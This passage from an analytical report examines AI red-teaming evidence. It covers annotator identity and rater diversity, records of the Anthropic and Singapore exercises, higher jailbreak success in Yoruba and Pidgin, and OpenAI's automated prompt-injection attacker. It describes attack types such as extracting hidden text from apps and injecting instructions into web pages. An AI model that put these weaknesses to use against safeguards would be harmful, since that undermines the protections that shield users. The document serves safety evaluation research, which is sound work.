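In Weidinger and colleagues' study, two annotators rated each dialogue on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't". If their ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person read both explanations and rated the dialogue too. For attacks on a demographic group, the annotators normally belonged to that group. To see whether this mattered, the researchers also collected ratings from annotators outside the group. The table shows how often each kind of annotator thought the model had definitely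 or probably broken the rule.

| Rule | In-group annotators | Out-group annotators | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Both rules together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

Members of the targeted group were clearly more likely to see hate speech, by nine points. The gap for stereotypes was small and could be due to chance. That doesn't show that membership matters less for stereotypes, because by the same rough calculation as before, the true gap could be anywhere from −4 to +10 points, a range that includes the gap found for hate speech.

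The preprint's combined figures are unreliable. Its text gives 45 per cent for insiders and 30 per cent for outsiders, its main table gives 45 and 39, and an appendix table gives 45 and 38. Outsiders saw violations in about 41 per cent of dialogues under each rule, so their combined rate should also be about 41 per cent. All three figures for outsiders therefore look too low, unless they cover a different set of dialogues. If 41 per cent is right, the combined gap is about four points instead of 15, and it may not be statistically significant. The separate figures for each rule are safer to quote.

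Even the gap for hate speech has more than one possible explanation. Annotators read that judging harm to a group is "best done by people who belong to that group", and that they themselves were well suited to the task. Reading this may have made them look harder for violations, or feel expected to find them. Also, only 17 per cent of the dialogues had ratings from both insiders and outsiders, so most of the comparison is between different dialogues. Kim and colleagues cite the study as showing that insiders rated the same conversation as more harmful, but this can apply to at most that 17 per cent.

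Insiders and outsiders seemed to differ in what they objected to, not only in how strict they were. In a sample of explanations read by Weidinger and colleagues, insiders more often objected when the model referred to their group indirectly or repeated a "positive" stereotype. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when a user said something offensive and the model failed to contradict it. If both patterns are real, each kind of annotator catches things the other misses. However, Kim and colleagues' participants, all insiders, also often blamed the chatbot for failing to refute biased remarks, so the second pattern may not be specific to outsiders.

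Belonging to the stereotyped group can also make people less willing to call a reply a failure. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants were hurt by a reply but forced themselves to rate it as safe, because it cited statistics and they wanted to keep their feelings out of the judgement. Some began to wonder whether the stereotype was true. An outsider who had never doubted their own worth might have found it easier to say that the statistics did not justify the conclusion.

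Weidinger and colleagues treat lived experience as a kind of expertise, and they assigned medical dialogues to medical professionals. But they collected mismatched ratings only for hate speech and stereotypes, so their comparison doesn't test professional expertise. Kim and colleagues cite research in which medical professionals who helped test health care systems found clinical risks that technical teams had missed. That fits the example of the pharmacist, although adding professionals to a team also adds people and hours.

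### Larger studies of raters

Some studies avoid the problem of different dialogues by having everyone judge the same outputs. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which earlier testers had tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers discarded the ratings of 19 people whose work looked careless, which left 104 raters, of whom 25 were white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. They counted a rater as judging a conversation unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and the like.

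A safety expert at the company had also labelled each conversation, and a panel of five experts had checked the label. The majority of raters disagreed with the expert label in 34 per cent of conversations. In 30 per cent, only the expert judged the conversation unsafe, and in 4 per cent, only the majority did. By this measure, a demographically mixed crowd recognised fewer failures than specialists who knew the rules. Most of those specialists had presumably not experienced the harms themselves.

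Majority voting accounts for some of this. About a third of the individual ratings were "unsafe". If a third of people would call a reply unsafe and five people review it, a majority will object 21 per cent of the time, but at least one will object 87 per cent of the time. A company that recruits varied reviewers and then follows the majority will lose many of the objections it recruited them for. If it acts on every objection, it will have far more replies to examine, and some objections will be mistakes.

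Latino raters agreed with each other more than other groups did by one measure, and white raters did by two others. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed these ratings together with others from the United States and India, about 101,000 in all from 252 people. Their model estimates that women report more safety risks than men among white and South Asian raters, but fewer among Asian raters. Comparing all the women with all the men would miss this, because the differences partly cancel out.

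In Homan and colleagues' models, race, gender, age, education and the stage of the project at which the rating took place explained 28 per cent of the variation in ratings. Allowing the effect of race to depend on the other factors raised this to 30 per cent, and also accounting for the individual rater and conversation raised it to 60 per cent. Demographic categories therefore give some idea of how a rater will judge, but two people in the same categories can still judge very differently.

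These results mainly show how strict people are in general. Only 22 per cent of the 350 conversations were on racial topics and 10 per cent on gender, so an overall comparison between groups can't show whether people notice harms to their own group. A study by Goyal and others, which Aroyo and colleagues summarise, addresses that question more directly. It found statistically significant differences between the toxicity ratings of African American and LGBTQ raters and those of raters in neither group.

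Researchers need an independent standard to tell whether a group notices more problems or just objects more readily. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compares ordinary raters of AI-generated images with raters who apply a written safety policy. On bias, Black raters agreed with the policy raters more than other groups did. This may mean they recognised bias that others overlooked. But if the policy raters were stricter than the public, as the experts were in Aroyo and colleagues' study, any group that objected often would agree with them more. The researchers also have no demographic data on the policy raters, and acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of knowing the policy from that of lived experience.

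Another approach is to check whether a group's ratings follow the severity of the harm. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) proposes measures of this and applies them to image ratings and to 107,620 comments rated for toxicity. Suppose insiders call 50 per cent of replies hateful and outsiders call 41 per cent hateful. If most of the insiders' extra objections are to the worst replies, they are probably noticing real harm. If the extra objections are spread evenly over mild and severe replies, insiders may just have a lower threshold for calling a reply hateful.

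*PluriHarms* (2026) also found systematic disagreement about what is harmful, using data on raters' psychological traits as well as their demographics. Participants rated prompts, not a model's replies, so the study is better evidence of what people think a chatbot should refuse than of who recognises a bad answer. The researchers warn that others could use their findings to profile or stereotype individuals. A company would be stereotyping if it assumed that every Black reviewer would object to the same things.

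### Recognition and elicitation

Moderately good evidence suggests that identity affects which problems people recognize. Several large sets of ratings show that groups judge harmful language differently, and in the one experiment that matched annotators to the targeted group, members of that group labeled more language as hate speech. The evidence is weaker for stereotypes, and none of these studies establishes that the additional objections were correct. Since there is often no agreed answer, the studies may be better evidence of whose objections a company would otherwise not hear.

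There is little evidence that a red teamer's identity changes which failures they find. Weidinger and colleagues' comparison of attackers found no significant advantage for insiders, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one and counted successes instead of distinct failures. Kim and colleagues show how experience of discrimination can give someone an idea for an attack, but not that outsiders would have missed the same failures. It is plausible that recruiting attackers by demographic group would find more failures, but these experiments don't confirm it.

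## What records of AI red-team exercises show

Experiments that vary who attacks a model are rare and small, but several organisations have published records of larger exercises, covering thousands of attacks by hundreds of people. None of the organisers set up a uniform team to compare with a varied one, so the records can suggest but not establish why some people found more problems than others.

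### A large crowd with a few busy members

Anthropic published one of the earliest and most detailed records, from its 2022 exercise with crowdworkers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) reports that the company paid 324 people in the United States to make its chatbots behave badly. Nearly all of them came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. They made 38,961 attacks, each a conversation and most no longer than four turns. The models are long obsolete, but the record is still useful evidence of how a crowd of red-teamers behaves.

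About 50 of the 324 participants made some 80 per cent of the attacks. They averaged more than 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 for everyone else. The headcount therefore greatly overstates how many people's ideas shaped the results. A company that recruits a varied crowd and lets people do as many tasks as they like may end up with mostly the ideas of the few who do the most.

Ganguli and colleagues also had another model score the chatbot's most harmful reply in each conversation, and used those scores to estimate each person's effectiveness. Some people were particularly effective. This is some evidence that ability carries over from one attack to the next, and in the ring simulations that condition favoured the best performers. But testers chose their own topics, and requests for advice on violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to get offensive language, so some of the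 difference between people may come from what they asked for. The score also ignores which failures a person found, so someone who got the same harmful reply many times would still look very effective.

The record can't show whether demographic differences mattered, because Anthropic collected people's survey answers about themselves anonymously, so nobody can match them to the attacks. Only 115 people filled in the survey, of whom about four in five were white and about two in three had a college degree.

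The crowd also missed some types of attack. Anthropic had trained the models partly on code, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no crowd attacks that involved writing code. Staff who tested the models informally found successful types of attack that were absent from the crowd's 38,961 attacks. This is the clearest sign in the record that different people find different problems. It doesn't show which difference between the two groups was responsible, because the staff both knew the models well and weren't paid per task.

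Some crowdworkers got replies they may have been unable to judge. A few asked how to make bombs or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether these people knew enough chemistry to tell a working recipe from nonsense. Testers who asked for private information sometimes got addresses that the model had made up.

### Testers who know the country

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) designed an exercise around local knowledge. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that in November 2024, 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, looked for cultural bias in four language models. They tested once in English and once in a language of their own country. They flagged 2,209 replies as biased, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them, or about 25 per tester, although IMDA gives the average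 as about 30.

Before the testing, the experts from each country voted on which kinds of bias concerned them most.

| Country | Leading concerns |
|---|---|
| China | national identity, geography, gender |
| India | caste, religion, gender |
| Indonesia | socio-economic status, geography, religion |
| Japan | gender, socio-economic status, race or ethnicity |
| Malaysia | race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status |
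| Singapore | race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status |
| South Korea | gender, geography, physical appearance |
| Thailand | national identity, socio-economic status, geography |
| Vietnam | geography, gender, age |

The experts voted before testing, so differences between countries in the table reflect what they expected rather than what they found. But the table shows what local people can add to a list of things to test for. The discussions drew on a benchmark that covers biases relevant to the United States and has no category for caste, so the Indian experts added one. The Vietnamese experts pointed out that age bias in their country tends to work against the young, whereas a Western tester assigned to look for age bias would probably have looked for insults to the old. Once caste is on the list, a company could assign any tester to look for caste bias, as Google DeepMind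 assigned demographic targets in its STAR study. IMDA did not test whether outsiders would do as well as local people.

Local knowledge also helps testers recognize problems in a model's output. One tester asked for a dialogue between three Singaporean men in prison for gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and the model named them Kok Wei, Siva and Razif. A Singaporean reader sees a Chinese, an Indian and a Malay name, each paired with a vice from a racial stereotype, which a reader from elsewhere may miss. In another case, a Thai tester gave the model a false and insulting explanation of an idiom about older women, and the model repeated it. The idiom describes someone clever or experienced, but a reader who didn't know that would have had no reason to object.

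A virtual round followed in December, in which 308 people from seven countries could log in at any time over 12 days. They flagged 3,104 replies, and annotators accepted 1,887 of them, or 61 per cent. That was nearly the same as the experts' 60 per cent, but each virtual participant contributed only about six accepted replies. The experts may have been better testers, or they may just have worked harder because they had travelled to Singapore for a scheduled event with a points scoreboard. The totals also don't show how many distinct failures either group found.

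### Whether models fail more in other languages

In the first Singapore challenge, 69.4 per cent of the 1,335 replies that annotators accepted were in regional languages. Annotators accepted 67 per cent of the replies that testers flagged in those languages and 49 per cent of those flagged in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that the testers' language skills affected the figures. People may write more natural prompts and notice more in the replies when they use their everyday language.

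The annotators also differed. Each country appointed one for its own language, while staff affiliated with IMDA scored the English replies. The 18-point gap could therefore come from the models, the testers or the annotators. IMDA calls annotation highly subjective and notes that acceptance rates varied significantly between countries.

The second challenge, in January 2026, avoided much of this disagreement. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to get seven simulated apps to leak a hidden piece of text. They had 90 minutes for the English versions and another 90 for versions in a regional language. A tester either obtained the text or didn't, so nobody had to judge whether a reply was harmful.

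IMDA sorted the attempts into four broad types and calculated the share of each that succeeded. For two types, attempts in regional languages succeeded more often than those in English, by 53 to 22 per cent and 59 to 48 per cent. For a third, the rates were almost the same, at 47 per cent in regional languages and 46 per cent in English. The fourth type relied on social and cultural cues, where local knowledge ought to help most, but it succeeded less often in regional languages (26 per cent) than in English (38 per cent).

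The same people attacked the same apps in both languages, which made the comparison fairer than in 2024. But solving an app in one language gave testers a good idea of how to solve it in the other, so they had an advantage in whichever half came second. Fluency still differed, and every tester spoke the regional language, so there was no group of outsiders using translation software.

The Vietnamese team quickly found a weakness and finished its easy challenges within 30 minutes, but the same approach did not work as well on apps in other regional languages, such as Malay. IMDA concludes that each language has its own weaknesses. This is one team's experience, but it suggests that success in one language is a poor guide to hiring testers for another.

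IMDA also highlights an app that leaked its text on the first attempt in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, but took 58 attempts in English. IMDA says the tester used the same generic question in both languages, but the successful attempts are worded differently in its earlier summary of the event, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). The example may still show a weakness in Khmer, but one tester's luck could explain part of the difference.

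A researcher can separate the effect of the language from that of the tester by putting the same requests to a model in each language. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues did this in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), using 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They adapted 172 from existing test sets and wrote 228 about harms specific to Nigeria, such as false election rumours and ethnic stereotypes. Two native speakers per language judged a sample of the replies, which works out at 120 for each model in each language. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful reply and how often it understood the requests in Yoruba.

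| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Pidgin | Harmful, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 48% | 25% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 12% | 6% | 92% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 23% | 41% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 46% | 11% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 28% | 1% | 8% |

In tests by Anyanwu and colleagues, attacks succeeded more often in Pidgin than in English against four of the six models, but in Yoruba against only two. Their abstract says that attacks succeeded more often in the Nigerian languages for most models, which is true of Pidgin but not of Yoruba. Most of the low Yoruba rates don't show that the models were safe. Qwen3 32B gave harmful replies to 1 per cent of the Yoruba requests because it understood hardly any of them, and some models repeated the request or produced unrelated stock phrases. Gemini 2.0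 Flash was the only model that understood nearly everything and still seldom gave a harmful reply.

GPT-4o Mini's results are the strongest evidence here for testing in several languages. The model gave harmful replies to 41 per cent of the Yoruba requests and 18 per cent of the English ones, and it refused 1 per cent of the Yoruba requests and 47 per cent of the English ones. A team that tested only in English would have missed many of these failures however skilled its members were, just as the English speakers in the probability model could not find the failures that appeared only in Tagalog.

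The study offers clearer support for using testers who know the language to recognize failures than to elicit them. Anyanwu and colleagues translated the Yoruba requests with Google Translate and had a native linguist correct them, but they relied on native speakers to judge the replies because they consider automated judges unreliable in these languages. They had no attackers to compare, since they gave every model a fixed set of requests. Comparing the 228 new requests with the 172 adapted ones might have shown whether local knowledge uncovers failures that existing test sets miss, but they report their main results by model, language and type of harm.

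### Instructions and rewards

The organisers of these exercises told testers to do different things and rewarded them differently.

| Exercise | What testers were to do | What they earned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | make a chatbot behave badly on any topic | mostly a fixed fee per five conversations |
| Singapore, 2024 | act as an ordinary user and bring out bias of five kinds | points, with more for short conversations and for variety |
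| Singapore, 2026 | extract hidden text from seven apps | points, with more for whoever got there first |
| STAR, 2024 | break a given rule, sometimes about a given group | pay for time spent |

The fee per task on Mechanical Turk encouraged people to work fast. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers wrote a fill-in-the-blanks request for insults and kept swapping in new words, which produced many attacks but little information. In the first Singapore challenge, a tester earned three points for eliciting bias with one prompt, two points for two prompts, and one point for three. IMDA reports that 86.1 per cent of the accepted replies took a single prompt and concludes that bias is easy to elicit. That may well be true, but the scoring also favoured single prompts, because IMDA wanted short conversations that would be easier to turn into an automated test.

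In 2026, all the testers competed on the same seven apps. An app was worth fewer points as more people solved it, and problems that weren't on the list earned no points. Only six people solved all seven apps in both languages. This scoring is a good way to measure how hard the apps are to break, but it gives testers no reason to look for anything new.

For their STAR study, Weidinger and colleagues compared the topics people explored in different exercises. They took equal random samples of up to 4,000 dialogues from their own study, Anthropic's 2022 exercise and the public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. They added dialogues that ordinary users of a commercial system had flagged for undesirable behaviour by the system. A program converted each dialogue into numbers representing its meaning and sorted the dialogues into 20 themes, which people labelled. The shares in this table are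 calculated from the published counts.

| Dialogues from | Three largest themes | Share in those three |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | help with malicious acts, sexually explicit stories, crime | 52% |
| DEF CON | refusals and AI training, personal and financial data, passwords | 43% |
| STAR | gender bias, racism, medicine and wellness | 56% |
| Ordinary users | advice, image analysis and software, refusals | 55% |

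Testers in the STAR study mostly kept to the topics in their instructions. Weidinger and colleagues point out that the other two exercises had more open-ended instructions but also produced clusters, in areas that the organisers had not described as main targets. They conclude that open-ended instructions do not give broader coverage than detailed ones. The counts support this, but they don't show that detailed instructions give broader coverage either. The three largest themes make up a larger share of the dialogues in STAR than in either of the other exercises, and the DEF CON dialogues are the most evenly spread. Detailed instructions did let the researchers control where the clusters fell.

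This comparison covers only topics, so it doesn't show how many failures were found. A theme with 1,000 dialogues might contain one failure or 50. The exercises also differed in people, models and time limits, and Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they compared existing datasets instead of running an experiment. They add that overly rigid instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, and suggest treating the instructions as starting points in that case.

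The ordinary users' dialogues suggest a gap that all three exercises share. Two themes, advice, and image analysis or software, make up 44 per cent of the dialogues that users flagged but less than 1 per cent of the red-team dialogues. This is partly because STAR's testers couldn't upload documents, and partly because people attacking a chatbot behave differently from people who want help choosing a laptop. Anthropic's crowd, the DEF CON visitors and STAR's demographically balanced testers all missed this area, so a wider range of attackers would probably not have fixed it. Telling testers to behave like ordinary users, as IMDA did, might help more.

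### Automated attackers and people

Developers increasingly use language models to attack other language models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as it uses for the corresponding stage of training its main models. The attacker earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defending models earned one for resisting and finishing their task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new ways to beat them.

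Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from a 2025 competition in prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page. They replaced the human-written attacks in these scenarios with new ones written by models, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, did about as well as the people when it wrote one attack without testing it, and better when it could test drafts on the target first. GPT-Red, which could also test its drafts, did best and substantially outperformed the people.

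The comparison covers only part of what a red team does. People had already decided what could go wrong in each scenario and what would count as an attack, so GPT-Red only had to find a way to carry out the attack. People also set the three goals in its most realistic test, against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and GPT-Red achieved all of them. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not universally better than people, who may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it did not consider.

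Average success rates also can't show whether a company could replace its human testers, because they don't measure how much the problems found by people and by the machine overlap. People who succeed in fewer scenarios would still be worth keeping if they succeeded in some where the machine fails. Wallace and colleagues do mention one case of overlap, in which GPT-Red found a kind of attack that was new to them and other researchers discovered it independently at about the same time.

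An automated attacker's methods can also become less varied as it trains. In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single defender, and it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When they trained the attacker against an unchanging defender, it did well against that defender but worse against others, and was again more likely to repeat itself. Training against many defenders with different strengths worked better. After the attacker trained against nine of them, its successful attacks on one did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that it had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

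The variety here came from the targets, since there was only one attacker. The evidence for it is fairly informal, because Wallace and colleagues judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks mainly by reading them. Many runs of one attacker may still share blind spots, much as the two star testers in the probability model kept missing the same failures. On ten internal tasks, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy ones, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red continued. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, so a company that used both would probably gain less variety than it would from two unrelated models.

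### Why success rates cannot rank teams

Most of these exercises report an attack success rate, but they calculate it in different ways.

| Exercise | What counts as a success | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | the attacker rates the attack as successful | all attacks |
| Singapore, 2024 | an annotator agrees that a flagged reply is biased | replies that testers flagged |
| Singapore, 2026 | the tester obtains the hidden text | all attempts |
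| Yoruba and Pidgin | native speakers judge the reply harmful | all requests, understood or not |
| GPT-Red, in one test | at least one attack on a goal works | all goals |

Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts to get a medical chatbot to reveal a patient's records. She thinks 20 worked, and an annotator agrees about 12 of those. Her success rate is 20 per cent by Anthropic's method. It is 60 per cent by the method of the first Singapore challenge, which leaves out the 80 attempts she didn't flag as successful. It is 12 per cent if only confirmed successes count, out of all attempts, and 100 per cent by the last method in the table, because she reached her one goal at least once. None of these figures shows whether her 12 confirmed successes exposed 12 different failures or the same one repeatedly.

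Success rates also depend on the number of tries. An attacker with a 10 per cent chance of success on each independent try has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and a 99.5 per cent chance in 50. Wallace and colleagues found that their automated attackers succeeded more often when allowed more queries to the defender. A team whose success rate is measured over 50 tries will therefore look far better than an equally skilled team measured over ten.

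A team can also lower its success rate by choosing harder targets. Suppose two teams both succeed in half of their attempts to elicit insults and in a tenth of their attempts to extract private data. The first team makes 80 attempts at insults and 20 at private data, and succeeds 42 per cent of the time. The second team does the reverse and succeeds 18 per cent of the time. The teams are equally skilled, and a company mainly worried about private data should prefer the second team's work.

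The system under attack affects the rate too. In Anthropic's exercise, the hardest models to attack were those that generated 16 replies and showed only the two that another model scored as least harmful. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that these models did well largely by being evasive. Anthropic assigned testers to models at random, which made the models comparable, but a team assigned only the evasive ones would look weak. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the 2025 competition against GPT-5.6, a newer model trained on GPT-Red's attacks, none worked. New attacks by GPT-Red on the same scenarios succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time. Ranking people against GPT-Red on those two figures would be unfair, because people wrote their attacks for older models while GPT-Red tailored its attacks to the new one.

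Success rates also depend on who judges the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers reread 1,000 of the attacks and rate each one's success on a five-point scale. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Among the reviewers and the original attacker, kappa was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the scale was reduced to success or failure, and to 0.55 when the attacker was also left out. Weidinger and colleagues got about 0.5 on a similar measure, even with trained annotators who explained their reasoning. Some raters counted a fictional story containing stereotypes as a violation while others did not, and some blamed the attacker for tricking the model. Disagreements like these could entirely explain a ten-point gap between the success rates of two red teams with different reviewers.
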